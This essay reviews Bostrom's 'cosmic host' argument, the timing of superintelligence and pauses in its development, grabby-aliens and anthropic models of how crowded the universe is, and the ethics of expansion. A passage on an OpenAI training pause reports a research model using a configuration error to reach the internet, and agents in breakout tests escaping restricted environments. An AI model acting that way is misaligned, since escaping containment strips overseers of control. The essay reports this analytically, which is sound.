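Cosmic norms, if they exist, probably have little effect here now. Humans mostly don't know what the norms require and have little motivation to follow them. Even if humans followed them perfectly, they could do almost nothing beyond Earth's surface. A superintelligence would be better at working out what the norms are and why anyone should follow them, and it could act on them across a far larger region. Bostrom concludes that a host that cares about that region may want us to build superintelligence,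 provided it expects the region to go better with one than without.

Whether a cosmic host would welcome our superintelligence depends on what kind we build. Bostrom thinks that almost any host would welcome one that fully shared its aims. A system with aims of its own could still be welcome if it cooperated, since it could trade with the host's other members and help uphold the cosmic order. If the system would be quarrelsome, the host might prefer that we not build it at all.

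Bostrom supports the claim about a fully aligned system with an extreme case, in which the host would prefer that Earth had no superintelligence. A system aligned with the host would work this out more reliably than we could and shut itself down. Bostrom concedes that creating a system and then stopping it may be worse than never creating it, but he thinks the option to stop greatly limits how much the host could lose.

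The limiting case protects the host but not humanity. If the host wanted this region empty, a system that shared that aim might destroy humanity as well as shut itself down. The case also assumes that engineers have managed to align an AI with norms that no human has seen. A system that misunderstood those norms might keep running because it wrongly believed that the host approved.

### One certain galaxy or a small chance of a hundred

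Bostrom thinks the host plausibly cares less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. The AI's cooperativeness may depend partly on its decision theory and partly on whether its goals are resource-satiable, meaning that a small share of resources can almost fully satisfy them.

Human values seem to be quite satiable. As Bostrom puts it, we would much rather have the certain use of one galaxy than a 1 per cent chance of using 100. Both options provide one galaxy on average (0.01 × 100 = 1), so an agent that values every extra galaxy as much as the last is indifferent between them. A simple model of satiable goals is an agent whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the number of galaxies. For this agent, the certain galaxy is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The prize would have to be 10,000 galaxies for the two options to be equally attractive.

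The difference would matter to anyone who had to share space with the new AI. Suppose the AI can either accept one galaxy peacefully or fight for 100, with a 2 per cent chance of winning and nothing if it loses. The agent that values all galaxies equally expects two galaxies from fighting, so it fights. For the square-root agent, fighting is worth 0.2 and peace is worth 1, so it accepts the one galaxy. By Ord's count, the reachable universe contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, so an AI content with a few could leave almost all of them to others.

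If failed alignment tends to produce resource-hungry AIs, the host may have a reason to want humans to solve alignment. Bostrom thinks this holds if failures could produce any of several competing goals, because each failure might then add another rival for resources.

It might not hold if failures always go wrong in the same way. Suppose every botched AI in the universe ends up wanting as many diamonds as possible to exist, and most of the host consists of such AIs. They might well prefer that we fail too, because our failed AI would turn its galaxies into diamonds, whereas an AI with human values would use them for humans.

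Even a shared goal might not be enough, because some goals refer to whoever holds them. Bostrom points out that if every member of the host wants high reward for itself, it does them little good for us to build another AI that wants the same for itself, and they would rather we built one that wanted high reward for them.

For the same reason, Bostrom rejects the argument that whatever we build would be fair because the host consists of AIs built by civilizations like ours, and ours would be one more draw from the same distribution. The host may include members with quite different origins, such as a deity, and its norms may give more weight to powerful members than to typical ones.

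A satiable AI is not necessarily good for humans, or vice versa. Some moral theories count a hundred flourishing galaxies as a hundred times as good as one, and an AI aligned with people who held such a theory would want vast resources. Bostrom also notes that giving an AI a highly satiable goal could be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes. Such an AI might suit the host perfectly and still harm humans, because even if it needed only one galaxy, it could take ours.

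### How delay could matter to the host

Builders also have to decide how fast to go. Bostrom considers three ways the timing of superintelligence could matter to the host. The passage of time could matter in itself, and timing could also affect how likely humanity is to ever build superintelligence and what kind it builds.

Bostrom tentatively treats the passage of time as comparatively unimportant, since a century is negligible on an astronomical scale. Delay could matter if the host cares about those who are alive now. About 5 per cent of all humans who have ever lived are alive today, and around 60 million people die each year. A few decades would hardly change the total number of animals that have ever lived, because so many already have. But if the number and sophistication of digital minds double every year or so, a one-year pause just before superintelligence could more than double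 the amount of digital life that precedes it.

If we live in a simulation, delaying superintelligence may also affect how much computation the simulator uses. A simulation that stops on a fixed date might need less computation if superintelligence arrives late, but one that stops when superintelligence arrives would need more.

Bostrom thinks the probability that humanity ever builds superintelligence is important and fairly clear. He expects most delays to reduce it, although he accepts that a race could end in a war that ruined everyone's chances of building it. Natural disasters are very unlikely to wipe out humanity within a few centuries. Man-made dangers are more pressing, and he expects them to grow as biotechnology, autonomous drones and AI improve.

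Bostrom worries about permanent stagnation as well as extinction. AI that automatically censors dissent or detects lies might allow one outlook to become permanently entrenched worldwide. Such a process could already be under way without anyone noticing, and the outcome may be settled long before its effects are visible.

Bostrom thinks the timing of superintelligence could have an important effect on its character, but that the direction of this effect is very unclear. With more time, researchers are more likely to solve alignment, and more people may come to see the reasons for respecting cosmic norms. But if developers reach superintelligence early, there may be less spare computing power, so its abilities might grow less explosively and be easier to manage. It is also unclear whether a human-aligned AI would be more agreeable to the host than a misaligned one.

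Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the host appears to disfavour delays that make it significantly more likely that humanity never builds superintelligence. If a delay doesn't do that, the host may prefer that humans take the time to solve alignment, as long as the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host.

### Two pauses of six months

Bostrom illustrates the danger of delay with two scenarios. In Scenario A, many developers are racing and one is about a year ahead. When the leader works out how to build superintelligence, it voluntarily waits six months to double-check its safety mechanisms. In Scenario B, shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, anti-AI campaigners persuade world leaders to ban running any advanced AI model anywhere for six months.

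The two pauses last equally long, but Bostrom thinks the global ban does more to raise the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. The voluntary pause no longer serves a purpose once a competitor catches up. During a ban, public opinion may harden against superintelligence, while the agencies that enforce the ban gain power and a reason to extend their mandate. This is a plausible guess about politics, but Bostrom offers no evidence on how often temporary bans become permanent.

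He has not applied the contrast to OpenAI's pause of September 2026, but that pause resembles Scenario A in several ways. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

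OpenAI began this pause alone and ended it within two weeks, so it can hardly have affected whether humanity ever builds superintelligence, and by Bostrom's reasoning the host would not have objected. But OpenAI was reacting to a failure of containment, whereas the developer in Scenario A is carrying out a planned check on a finished design. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the company's fixes. Nobody outside a company has to agree that the problem is solved before a voluntary pause ends, which is partly why such a pause is unlikely to become permanent.

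It is less clear how a proposal for coordinated pacing from the same year fits this argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers a case in which American and Chinese projects are equally advanced just before dangerous systems arrive. Neither could pause alone without falling behind, but the two sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

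Like the global ban, this agreement has inspectors and government involvement, which Bostrom fears might outlast their purpose. But it also has an end date and wouldn't need a popular movement against AI. Bostrom says that a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials introduce it for practical reasons than if it comes from a campaign that stigmatises superintelligence. Two rivals who both want to resume would also have a strong incentive to let the agreement lapse. So by the standards of the 2024 argument, the host should object much less to this kind of truce than to Scenario B, even though both require international enforcement.

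Some people expect even a short pause to be fatal for a different reason. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, and that a pause would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. But wolajacy also says that Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would continue. That suggests superintelligence would arrive late, which would be a much smaller loss for the host than if it never arrived.

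### The case from people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aliens and simulations aside as "arcane" and asks what would be best for people who already exist. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will die without some radical advance in medicine.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, he supposes that everybody could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

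$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the promise of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1400), *p*<sub>0</sub> the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best waiting time is then

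$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent. If safety work reduces it by only 1 per cent of its current level each year, waiting achieves too little and the model says to launch immediately. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about nine years, and the remaining risk at launch is still 19 per cent. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, 20 months is enough.

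Bostrom then adds complications, such as people caring less about the distant future or valuing extra years less as life gets longer. The most important complication for pauses is that safety research may progress fastest just after a capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. He sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

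Bostrom still worries least about a pause in which a leader uses up its own lead, although he notes that current leads are only a few months. He thinks a government moratorium could push work into the military or last too long, and that a tightly enforced global prohibition has the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

The 2024 and 2026 arguments support similar pauses for different reasons. Time is decisive for people alive today, because about 170,000 of them die every day, but it matters little to the host. A safe 300-year delay should hardly trouble the host if there were no danger of humanity giving up, but everyone now alive would miss the benefits. The papers' agreement about global bans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on Bostrom's judgement that such bans tend to persist.

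The 2026 calculation counts only the life-years of existing people, so human extinction is no worse in the model than the deaths of everyone alive at the time. Many people would reject that because they care whether humanity continues. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also planned to analyse what timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done".

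### Speaking for an authority nobody can consult

An obvious worry is that a company with commercial reasons to hurry could cite the 2024 argument to claim that the highest authorities in the cosmos are on its side. Nobody can ask the host whether this is true. Its supposed preference for speed is inferred from guesses about what it values and what humans would build, and it is already uncertain whether a host with norms exists at all.

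Bostrom says only that the cosmic host "might favor" a short timeline, and he adds that his paper doesn't cover everything that matters. He also says the host may want a high probability both that we build superintelligence and that it turns out to be a good cosmic citizen. Wanting a good citizen could easily be a reason to slow down, because the damage from an aggressive superintelligence could spread to regions that other members of the host already hold, while the host would miss one new member if humanity never built superintelligence.

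The unknown effect of timing on character is a more serious problem, because it could outweigh the effect that Bostrom considers clear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a pause humanity has a 95 per cent chance of eventually building superintelligence, and that a superintelligence it builds has a 70 per cent chance of being a good cosmic citizen. The host then has a 66.5 per cent chance of getting a good citizen. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of building superintelligence to 90 per cent but raises the chance that it is a good citizen to 80 per cent. The host's chance of getting a good citizen rises to 72 per cent, and its chance of getting a bad one falls from 28.5 to 18 per cent. If the pause has no effect on character, the chance of getting a good citizen falls to 63 per cent.

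Bostrom could reply that when we have no idea which way an effect goes, the possibilities cancel out and we should act on the considerations we do understand. That would be reasonable if we were completely ignorant, but he gives specific reasons on both sides, and further research on alignment could show which are stronger. With the numbers above, the pause only needs to raise the chance of a good citizen from 70 to 74 per cent for the host to do better.

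## How much space expanding civilizations would leave for one another

Bostrom's argument leaves open whether a superintelligence from Earth would ever meet another civilization. It could fill the reachable universe without taking anything from others if expanding civilizations are very rare, but if they are common, most of the galaxies it could reach will already belong to others when it arrives. A few researchers have tried to work out which is more likely, using little evidence beyond the current age of the universe, the history of life on Earth and the lack of any visible sign of other civilizations.

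The best-known attempt to estimate this space is the model of grabby civilizations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "loud" aliens, who expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they hold, from "quiet" aliens, who lack at least one of these traits. Grabby civilizations are a simple kind of loud aliens. In the model, they all expand at the same speed, and each stops only where it meets another. No new one can start in space that another already holds.

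The model has three adjustable numbers: how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time, how common such civilizations are overall, and how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each to within roughly a factor of four.

### Hard steps

The first number comes from a model of evolution that Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Carter supposed that lifeless matter has to pass through a series of steps, such as simple life and then complex life, before it produces a civilization. A hard step is one that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, so nearly all planets fail. If *n* hard steps have to happen in order within a time *T*, the chance that they all do is

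$$P \propto T^n$$

A planet with twice as much time has twice the chance of completing one hard step, and 64 times the chance of completing six. Cancer researchers use the same model, because a single cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

The model also implies that on the few planets that succeed, the hard steps and the time left over at the end divide the habitable period into equal parts on average, even if some steps are far harder than others. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life. That makes about five equal parts, four for the hard steps and one for the time left. But life seems to have appeared only about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 hard steps.

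Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value for the power *n*, with 3 to 12 as the plausible range. They apply this estimate to galaxy-sized regions as well as single planets. This is a lot to infer from two intervals on one planet, and the later results are sensitive to the value of *n*.

### Why humanity looks early

About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. If a civilization requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. So if planets around long-lived stars are habitable, most civilizations should appear on them, in the very distant future.

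By that standard, humanity has appeared surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, six hard steps would put humanity among about the earliest 11 per cent.

They explain this by a deadline. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, a civilization can appear in empty space only before then, so the comparison should leave out the distant future. Similarly, someone who finds a popular beach empty has probably come early in the morning, even though most visitors come later.

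They also use humanity's date to estimate the second number, the overall frequency of grabby civilizations. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual for the start of such a civilization. They can then treat the present date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as one random draw from all the starting dates. Those dates follow a steep power law and so cluster together, which lets a single draw fix the frequency to within roughly a factor of two.

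This works even if our descendants never expand. Hanson and colleagues compare it to standing on a strange planet and judging, from how things bounce, that you could jump more than twice as high as on Earth. You would have learned something about the planet's gravity without jumping.

### Why nobody is in sight

In the model, other grabby civilizations already hold a third to a half of the universe, on average, when a new one starts. Those that are visible would mostly look far bigger than the full Moon. Astronomers have found none, which the model explains with the third number, expansion speed.

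As in Ord's example, a civilization that travels at close to the speed of light arrives almost as soon as its light does. It is therefore visible from very few places it hasn't already taken, and most observers in the remaining places will see no sign of such civilizations.

Hanson and colleagues find that expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit very badly with the fact that we see no other civilizations, and conclude that civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. In one of their simulations, with expansion at exactly half the speed of light, more than three-quarters of new civilizations could already see another one, so the true speed is probably higher.

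The inference fails if grabby civilizations alter their galaxies in ways astronomers haven't learned to recognise. They could then be expanding much more slowly, and Hanson and colleagues suggest searching the sky for long circular arcs where altered regions border untouched ones.

### Where the neighbours would be

From these three numbers, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe by volume. If humanity expanded too, it would meet one of them after roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light and the power is six, the middle half of the simulated waiting times runs from about 490 million to 2.2 billion years. At three-quarters of the speed of light and a power of 12, it runs from about 190 million to 880 million years.

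Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Hanson and colleagues count about 70 million galaxies in a cube 3.26 billion light years across. At that density, a cube with one million galaxies would be about 800 million light years across, which is roughly the distance between neighbours. Their full range corresponds to distances from about 370 million to 2.5 billion light years.

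Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies reachable from Earth, and even 30 million would be only 0.15 per cent of them. The two counts are based on different definitions of a galaxy, so the percentage is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it suggests that in this model neighbours would take nearly everything we could otherwise reach.

With a power of six, the model also implies that there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way. For us to expect one there today, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, even if quiet civilizations last a million years on average. Ratios this high are hard to reconcile with humanity having a decent chance of spreading to other galaxies, because they imply that civilizations at our stage almost never spread that far.

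An earlier model leaves out the hard steps but puts neighbouring civilizations at similar distances. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, assumed that civilizations appear in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, excluding those recently sterilised by a nearby gamma-ray burst. On that assumption, humanity would be only slightly early even if nobody expanded, so no deadline is needed to explain its timing. He set how often expanding civilizations appear mainly by supposing that humanity arrived at an average time or fairly late.

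Olson found that the nearest visible civilization would probably be on the order of a billion light years away. In each of his 27 scenarios, its typical apparent size is between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sky, where 1 per cent is the area of about 2,000 full Moons. He took expansion speeds as low as a tenth of light speed seriously, so he was more hopeful than Hanson and colleagues that a search might find something.

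### A crowded universe from the self-indication assumption

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, also leads to the conclusion that the universe is crowded, without assuming hard steps or a deadline. A 2019 simulation combined SIA with the fact that nobody has colonised the Milky Way.

The main unknown in this simulation is *f*, the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilization able to spread between galaxies. Before we look at any evidence, *f* could lie almost anywhere across a hundred or more orders of magnitude. About 1.74 × 10<sup>16</sup> planets were near enough and old enough for such a civilization to have reached us by now at 80 per cent of the speed of light. *f* is almost certainly lower than 10<sup>−15</sup>, because at that value we would expect about 17 arrivals, and the chance of no arrivals would be about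 one in 36 million.

SIA pushes *f* upwards, because a hypothesis on which life and intelligence arise ten times as often gets ten times the weight. When these two pressures act on a very broad starting distribution, the median is approximately

$$f \approx \frac{\ln 2}{N} = \frac{0.69}{1.74 \times 10^{16}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-17},$$

where *N* is the number of planets from which somebody could have reached us. The simulation's own median was 3.9 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. At that value, we should expect about 0.7 civilizations to have arrived already. In other words, SIA makes expanding civilizations about as common as they can be without making an uncolonised Milky Way very surprising.

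The simulation then followed civilizations as they spread from random points and compared their arrival times with those of probes leaving Earth now. On average, other civilizations had taken 95 per cent of the reachable universe before the probes from Earth got there.

Others would have reached part of the remaining 5 per cent later, and the rest would have stayed empty. In the main case of the 2019 simulation, these parts are 64 and 36 per cent, and the work's later calculations use 64 per cent. Its summary gives about 70 and 30 per cent, which appears to be a loose rounding. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, because other assumptions about when planets form and how long civilizations take to evolve put the first part anywhere from 49 to 81 per cent.

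Take 100 galaxies that probes from Earth could reach. With the main case's figures:

- other civilizations already hold 95 of them when the probes arrive;
- 3.2 are empty, but another civilization would have come later;
- 1.8 are empty, and nobody else would ever have used them.

If humanity expands, it takes 3.2 galaxies that later arrivals would otherwise use. If it stays at home, others eventually use 98.2 of the 100 galaxies, leaving 1.8 unused. That unused number ranges from about 1.0 to 2.6 under the highest and lowest estimates for later arrivals, still assuming that humanity would get five galaxies by expanding.

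These are averages over very different possible universes. At the median value of *f*, humanity would be the first to reach only 0.5% of galaxies, and other civilizations would eventually reach nearly all of those too. The average is ten times higher because it includes less likely cases where civilizations are much rarer.

The results hardly depend on how fast probes travel, provided they can stop at galaxies along the way to regain speed. Slower probes reach fewer galaxies, but civilizations could then be more common without any having reached us, and the two effects cancel out.

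### Pessimism about speed and survival

SIA also affects what we should expect of our own future. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) studied two quantities that researchers usually have to guess, the chance *q* that a civilization like ours goes on to expand across the cosmos and the greatest practical speed of expansion *v*, as a fraction of the speed of light. They found that SIA divides the original probability of each value of *q* by *q*, and of each value of *v* by *v*³, then rescales the results to sum to one.

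Both changes favour low values, because civilizations that expand rarely or slowly leave more room for others like us to appear. If you initially think speed limits of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely, SIA favours the slower one by a factor of 9³, or 729, making you 99.9 per cent confident in it. If you are undecided between a 1 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of ever expanding, SIA makes you 98 per cent confident in the lower figure.

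An empty sky partly reverses the change in speed, because slow civilizations ought to be visible. If a survey would detect a fraction *d* of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached us, and it finds none, the weight on each speed becomes

$$\frac{P(v)}{v^3 + d\,(1-v^3)}.$$

In the example above, a survey that could detect half of these civilizations but found none would reduce confidence in the slow option from 99.9 to about 63 per cent. A perfect survey that found none would return it to 50 per cent. Hanson and colleagues assume that astronomers would already have noticed any visible grabby civilization, while Olson and Ord leave open how much current observations would have revealed. This difference largely explains why Hanson and colleagues are confident in high speeds and Olson and Ord are not.

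A civilization can return to its original estimate of *q* only by beginning to expand, since no survey can undo the pessimism. Olson and Ord conclude that SIA raises the estimate of every independent risk that all civilizations at our stage must face, including extinction. An SIA follower should therefore expect many neighbours and a lower chance that humanity will ever join them.

They also treat this as a test of SIA. If very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, the predictions about speed and the gloomy prediction about survival will both look wrong, since they come from the same reasoning. Many people may already distrust a theory that uses the existence of humans to predict how fast a spacecraft can go.

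### One model under several rules

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook applied several rules for reasoning from one's own existence to the same model to see how much the results depend on the choice of rule. He accounted for today's date, Earth's age and remaining habitable time, and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. He ran each calculation three times, starting from pessimistic, balanced and optimistic assumptions about how easily life evolves.

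Two of the rules are versions of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with different reference classes. One class contains only observers in civilizations that have not become grabby. The other also includes everyone in grabby civilizations.

Cook prefers to leave the probabilities as they are and decide which possible universes a person should plan for. A universe gets more weight if it contains more copies of her facing the same choice, and if more depends on what they choose. The weights therefore depend on her values. A total utilitarian wants the largest sum of welfare, so she gives more weight to universes where humanity would control a lot of space. An average utilitarian wants the highest average welfare, so she cares about humanity's share of all the space that civilizations control.

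The table gives the resulting weight, in per cent, on humanity being alone in the observable universe.

| Rule | Life is hard | Balanced | Life is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Planning as a total utilitarian | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Planning as an average utilitarian | 94 | 89 | 70 |
| SSA, civilizations that are not grabby | 92 | 85 | 64 |
| SSA, all observers | 95 | 89 | 68 |

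Changing the rule affects the answer far more than changing the biology does. With balanced assumptions and the same observations, a different rule shifts the answer from near certainty that others exist to 85 per cent confidence that they don't.

Of the universes Cook simulated, the one that best fits our observations has about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a region the size of the observable universe. They already hold about 22 per cent of it, and humanity would get only about 0.1 per cent of the space it could otherwise affect. The universe that matters most to a total utilitarian has only about 150 such civilizations, and humanity would get 31 per cent. A total utilitarian should plan mainly for universes like the second, because her choices affect much more there.

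Expectations about other civilizations could change these weights again. If meetings between civilizations usually end in wars that badly harm everyone, a total utilitarian has more reason to plan for an empty universe, where there is more to gain. If trade between them is extremely profitable, an average utilitarian has reason to plan for a crowded one.

A person who doubts every one of these rules can still use the 100 galaxies. Suppose she gives a 90 per cent chance to the crowded universe of the 2019 simulation and 10 per cent to humanity being alone. The expected number of galaxies that nobody else would ever use is then

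$$0.9 \times 1.8 + 0.1 \times 100 = 11.6.$$

Ten of the 11.6 come from the possibility that humanity is alone. So for anyone not fully committed to SIA, the value of humanity's expansion may depend more on a modest chance that there are no other civilizations than on the details of a universe with many of them.

These encounters are far in the future. In the universe that best fits the observations, the chance that light from a grabby civilization first reaches Earth in the next century is about one in twenty million. Cook nevertheless thinks the results matter for the design of artificial general intelligence. Humanity may hand control of its future to such a system, whose values and commitments could be fixed early and still be in force when it meets other civilizations. He suggests that people could try to design it to make conflict less likely.

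### The dispute over humanity's early arrival

Cook's SSA results contradict those of Hanson and colleagues, who in effect use SSA with non-grabby civilizations as the reference class and conclude that we have neighbours. He argues that they switch reference classes partway through. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but argue that humanity is early by comparing it with civilizations on every kind of planet.

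If we compare ourselves only with civilizations on planets like Earth, several hard steps fit the evidence well, but humanity isn't especially early. Star formation is declining, so all such civilizations will appear within about 50 billion years. If we compare ourselves with civilizations on every kind of planet, and many planets stay habitable for a very long time, then the fact that we live on a short-lived one is evidence that there are few hard steps. Cook concludes that many hard steps and very long-lived planets are incompatible, but Hanson and colleagues' argument that humanity looks early requires both.

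Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this only repeats his own point. He argues that our early date forces us to accept either few hard steps or short-lived planets only if there is no deadline. Grabby civilizations impose a deadline by taking the long-lived planets before life there can use the extra time.

He also objects to Cook's starting assumptions. Cook's three sets of assumptions have medians of zero, one and three hard steps. Their median for the longest habitable lifetime is about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion. He says an analysis that gives so little weight to many hard steps and long lifetimes can't show that the two are incompatible.

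Under Cook's more generous assumptions, with a median of 500 billion years for the longest habitable lifetime, SSA still gives about a 58 per cent chance that we are alone. Hanson answers that most of the weight in that result falls on universes with too few grabby civilizations to create a deadline, so the result can't count against the deadline as an explanation.

As Hanson argues, a deadline would explain our early date. A universe where only short-lived planets are habitable would explain it too, as Hanson and colleagues acknowledged in their paper, so the date alone doesn't show that there is a deadline. Cook's wider test suggests that this second explanation remains a serious alternative even for someone who starts out expecting long-lived planets to be habitable.

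Much therefore depends on red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that live longest. A planet has to orbit close to one to be warm enough for liquid water, and at that distance it may always keep the same side facing the star and suffer from its flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that many planets are covered in ocean, which would protect life from most of these problems. They also find that small stars would have to be almost entirely uninhabitable, not just much less suitable than large ones, to explain why we appeared so early.

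If astronomers showed that red dwarfs can support advanced life, Cook's model under SSA would favour the existence of grabby civilizations in the part of the universe we could affect. SIA predicts them there whether or not red dwarfs can support advanced life.

### Whether civilizations expand at all

All these models assume that at least some civilizations keep spreading across huge distances. Hanson and colleagues defend this with examples from Earth, where species, cultures and organisations have tended to move into new territory when it offered resources. Expansion doesn't require individuals to want it, because groups that expand leave more descendants. Even if nearly all civilizations stay at home, a few exceptions could fill most of the universe.

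The examples all come from one planet, and none involves a journey of millions of years between galaxies. In the self-published paper *Against Grabby Expansion*, Sebastian (2026) objects that the drawbacks of expansion outweigh the benefits for advanced minds, but the paper's simulation assumes those drawbacks, so it adds little support.

A more serious difficulty is that SIA strongly favours universes in which no civilization can leave its own solar system, because they could contain enormous numbers of civilizations like ours, none of which would have reached us. The 2019 simulation excluded these universes by assuming that at least one in 10,000 intelligent civilizations spreads between galaxies, and Cook assumed at least one in 100.

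These universes are left out because if nobody can expand, humanity can't either, and no decision made on Earth affects who gets the galaxies. Leaving them out is reasonable when preparing for a choice about expansion, but it makes the figure of 95 galaxies in 100 conditional on expansion being possible. Someone who accepts SIA and only wants to predict the future would have to put much of their confidence in a universe full of civilizations that never expand.

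## Whether expanding would wrong the civilizations that come later

In the main case of the 2019 simulation, an expanding humanity takes 3.2 of every 100 reachable galaxies from civilizations that would otherwise have used them later. Whether this wrongs anyone depends on who loses the space, and on which losses count as wrongs. Displacement could affect three groups:

- existing civilizations, which already live where the probes arrive;
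- latecomers, which arise somewhere else and find that humanity already holds the space around them;
- civilizations that never arise, because humanity had already used the planets where they would have evolved.

Moral theories treat these groups differently. On a total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, no matter who enjoys it. On a person-affecting view, an act can be wrong only if it makes someone who would exist anyway worse off. On a rights view, it matters whether someone has a claim to the space, perhaps because they got there first or are owed a fair share.

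The literature on space ethics is mostly about microbes and the contamination of planets, so one has to work out many cases involving civilizations from general theories.

### Civilizations that are already there

Invading an inhabited planet looks wrong on almost any view. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) says in *Against the Empire* that expanding to take control of resources that another intelligent species holds would be an act of aggression, even harder to justify than seizing resources on Earth today.

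First occupancy, the principle that whoever holds a thing first may keep it, only partly supports him. Humanity occupies one planet and has a few machines elsewhere. If probes from another civilization settled a star 50 light years away, they would take nothing humans hold, though they would take much of humanity's future. A civilization as young as ours would therefore need a claim to more than it already occupies.

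The person-affecting view is the strictest about expansion. The inhabitants would exist anyway, so any harm to them counts in full. Most of the colonists would never have been born without the colony, so their happy lives don't count as a benefit to weigh against that harm.

On the total view, those lives do count. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, holds that a given pleasure matters equally in any species and at any location. He concludes that colonizing space is usually an improvement, unless it hurts the colonists or hurts native life more than it helps the colonists. By the same reasoning, if aliens were capable of much better experiences than humans, humanity might have to destroy itself to make room for them. Baum describes two civilizations racing to self-destruct first, each convinced that the other would do more good. He accepts that this sounds absurd but regards it as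 an ordinary sacrifice for the greater good. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject the total view.

Even a careful civilization might displace somebody by mistake. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* lists ways that deliberately seeding apparently lifeless planets with microbes could destroy undetected native life. For example, the native life might be too sparse to notice, leave unfamiliar chemical traces, or starve once the newcomers took its resources. Crawford (2015), in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, argues that for most planets, only a visit could establish whether there is life. A probe would therefore have to check for life before it started building, and it would need instructions for what to do if it found any.

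### Latecomers

The principle of first occupancy favours humanity over civilizations that arrive later. The philosopher John Locke thought that people could acquire unowned land by working on it, provided that they left "enough, and as good" for others. Published applications of this condition to alien civilizations are hard to find, but it would presumably require humanity to leave enough resources of similar quality for latecomers.

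Suppose each early civilization holds a million galaxies, which is within Hanson and colleagues' range, and a latecomer finds only one free. Its 100 billion stars seem enough for any need we can imagine, but the latecomer clearly has much less than the others. If fairness means having enough, humanity could take nearly everything and leave each latecomer one galaxy. If it means equal shares, humanity would have to leave far more, and someone would have to decide whether each civilization or each individual gets an equal share, as with Bostrom's voting schemes.

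Locke's condition also has a well-known problem when the supply is limited. Whoever takes the last free galaxy wrongs the next civilization by leaving it none. Whoever took the galaxy before that therefore left only one that nobody could rightfully take, and the same reasoning extends back to the first, so nobody could rightfully take any galaxy. A common solution requires only that others end up no worse off overall than if the space had stayed unclaimed. Humanity could meet this weaker condition by compensating latecomers, for example with knowledge that would have taken them a million years to acquire.

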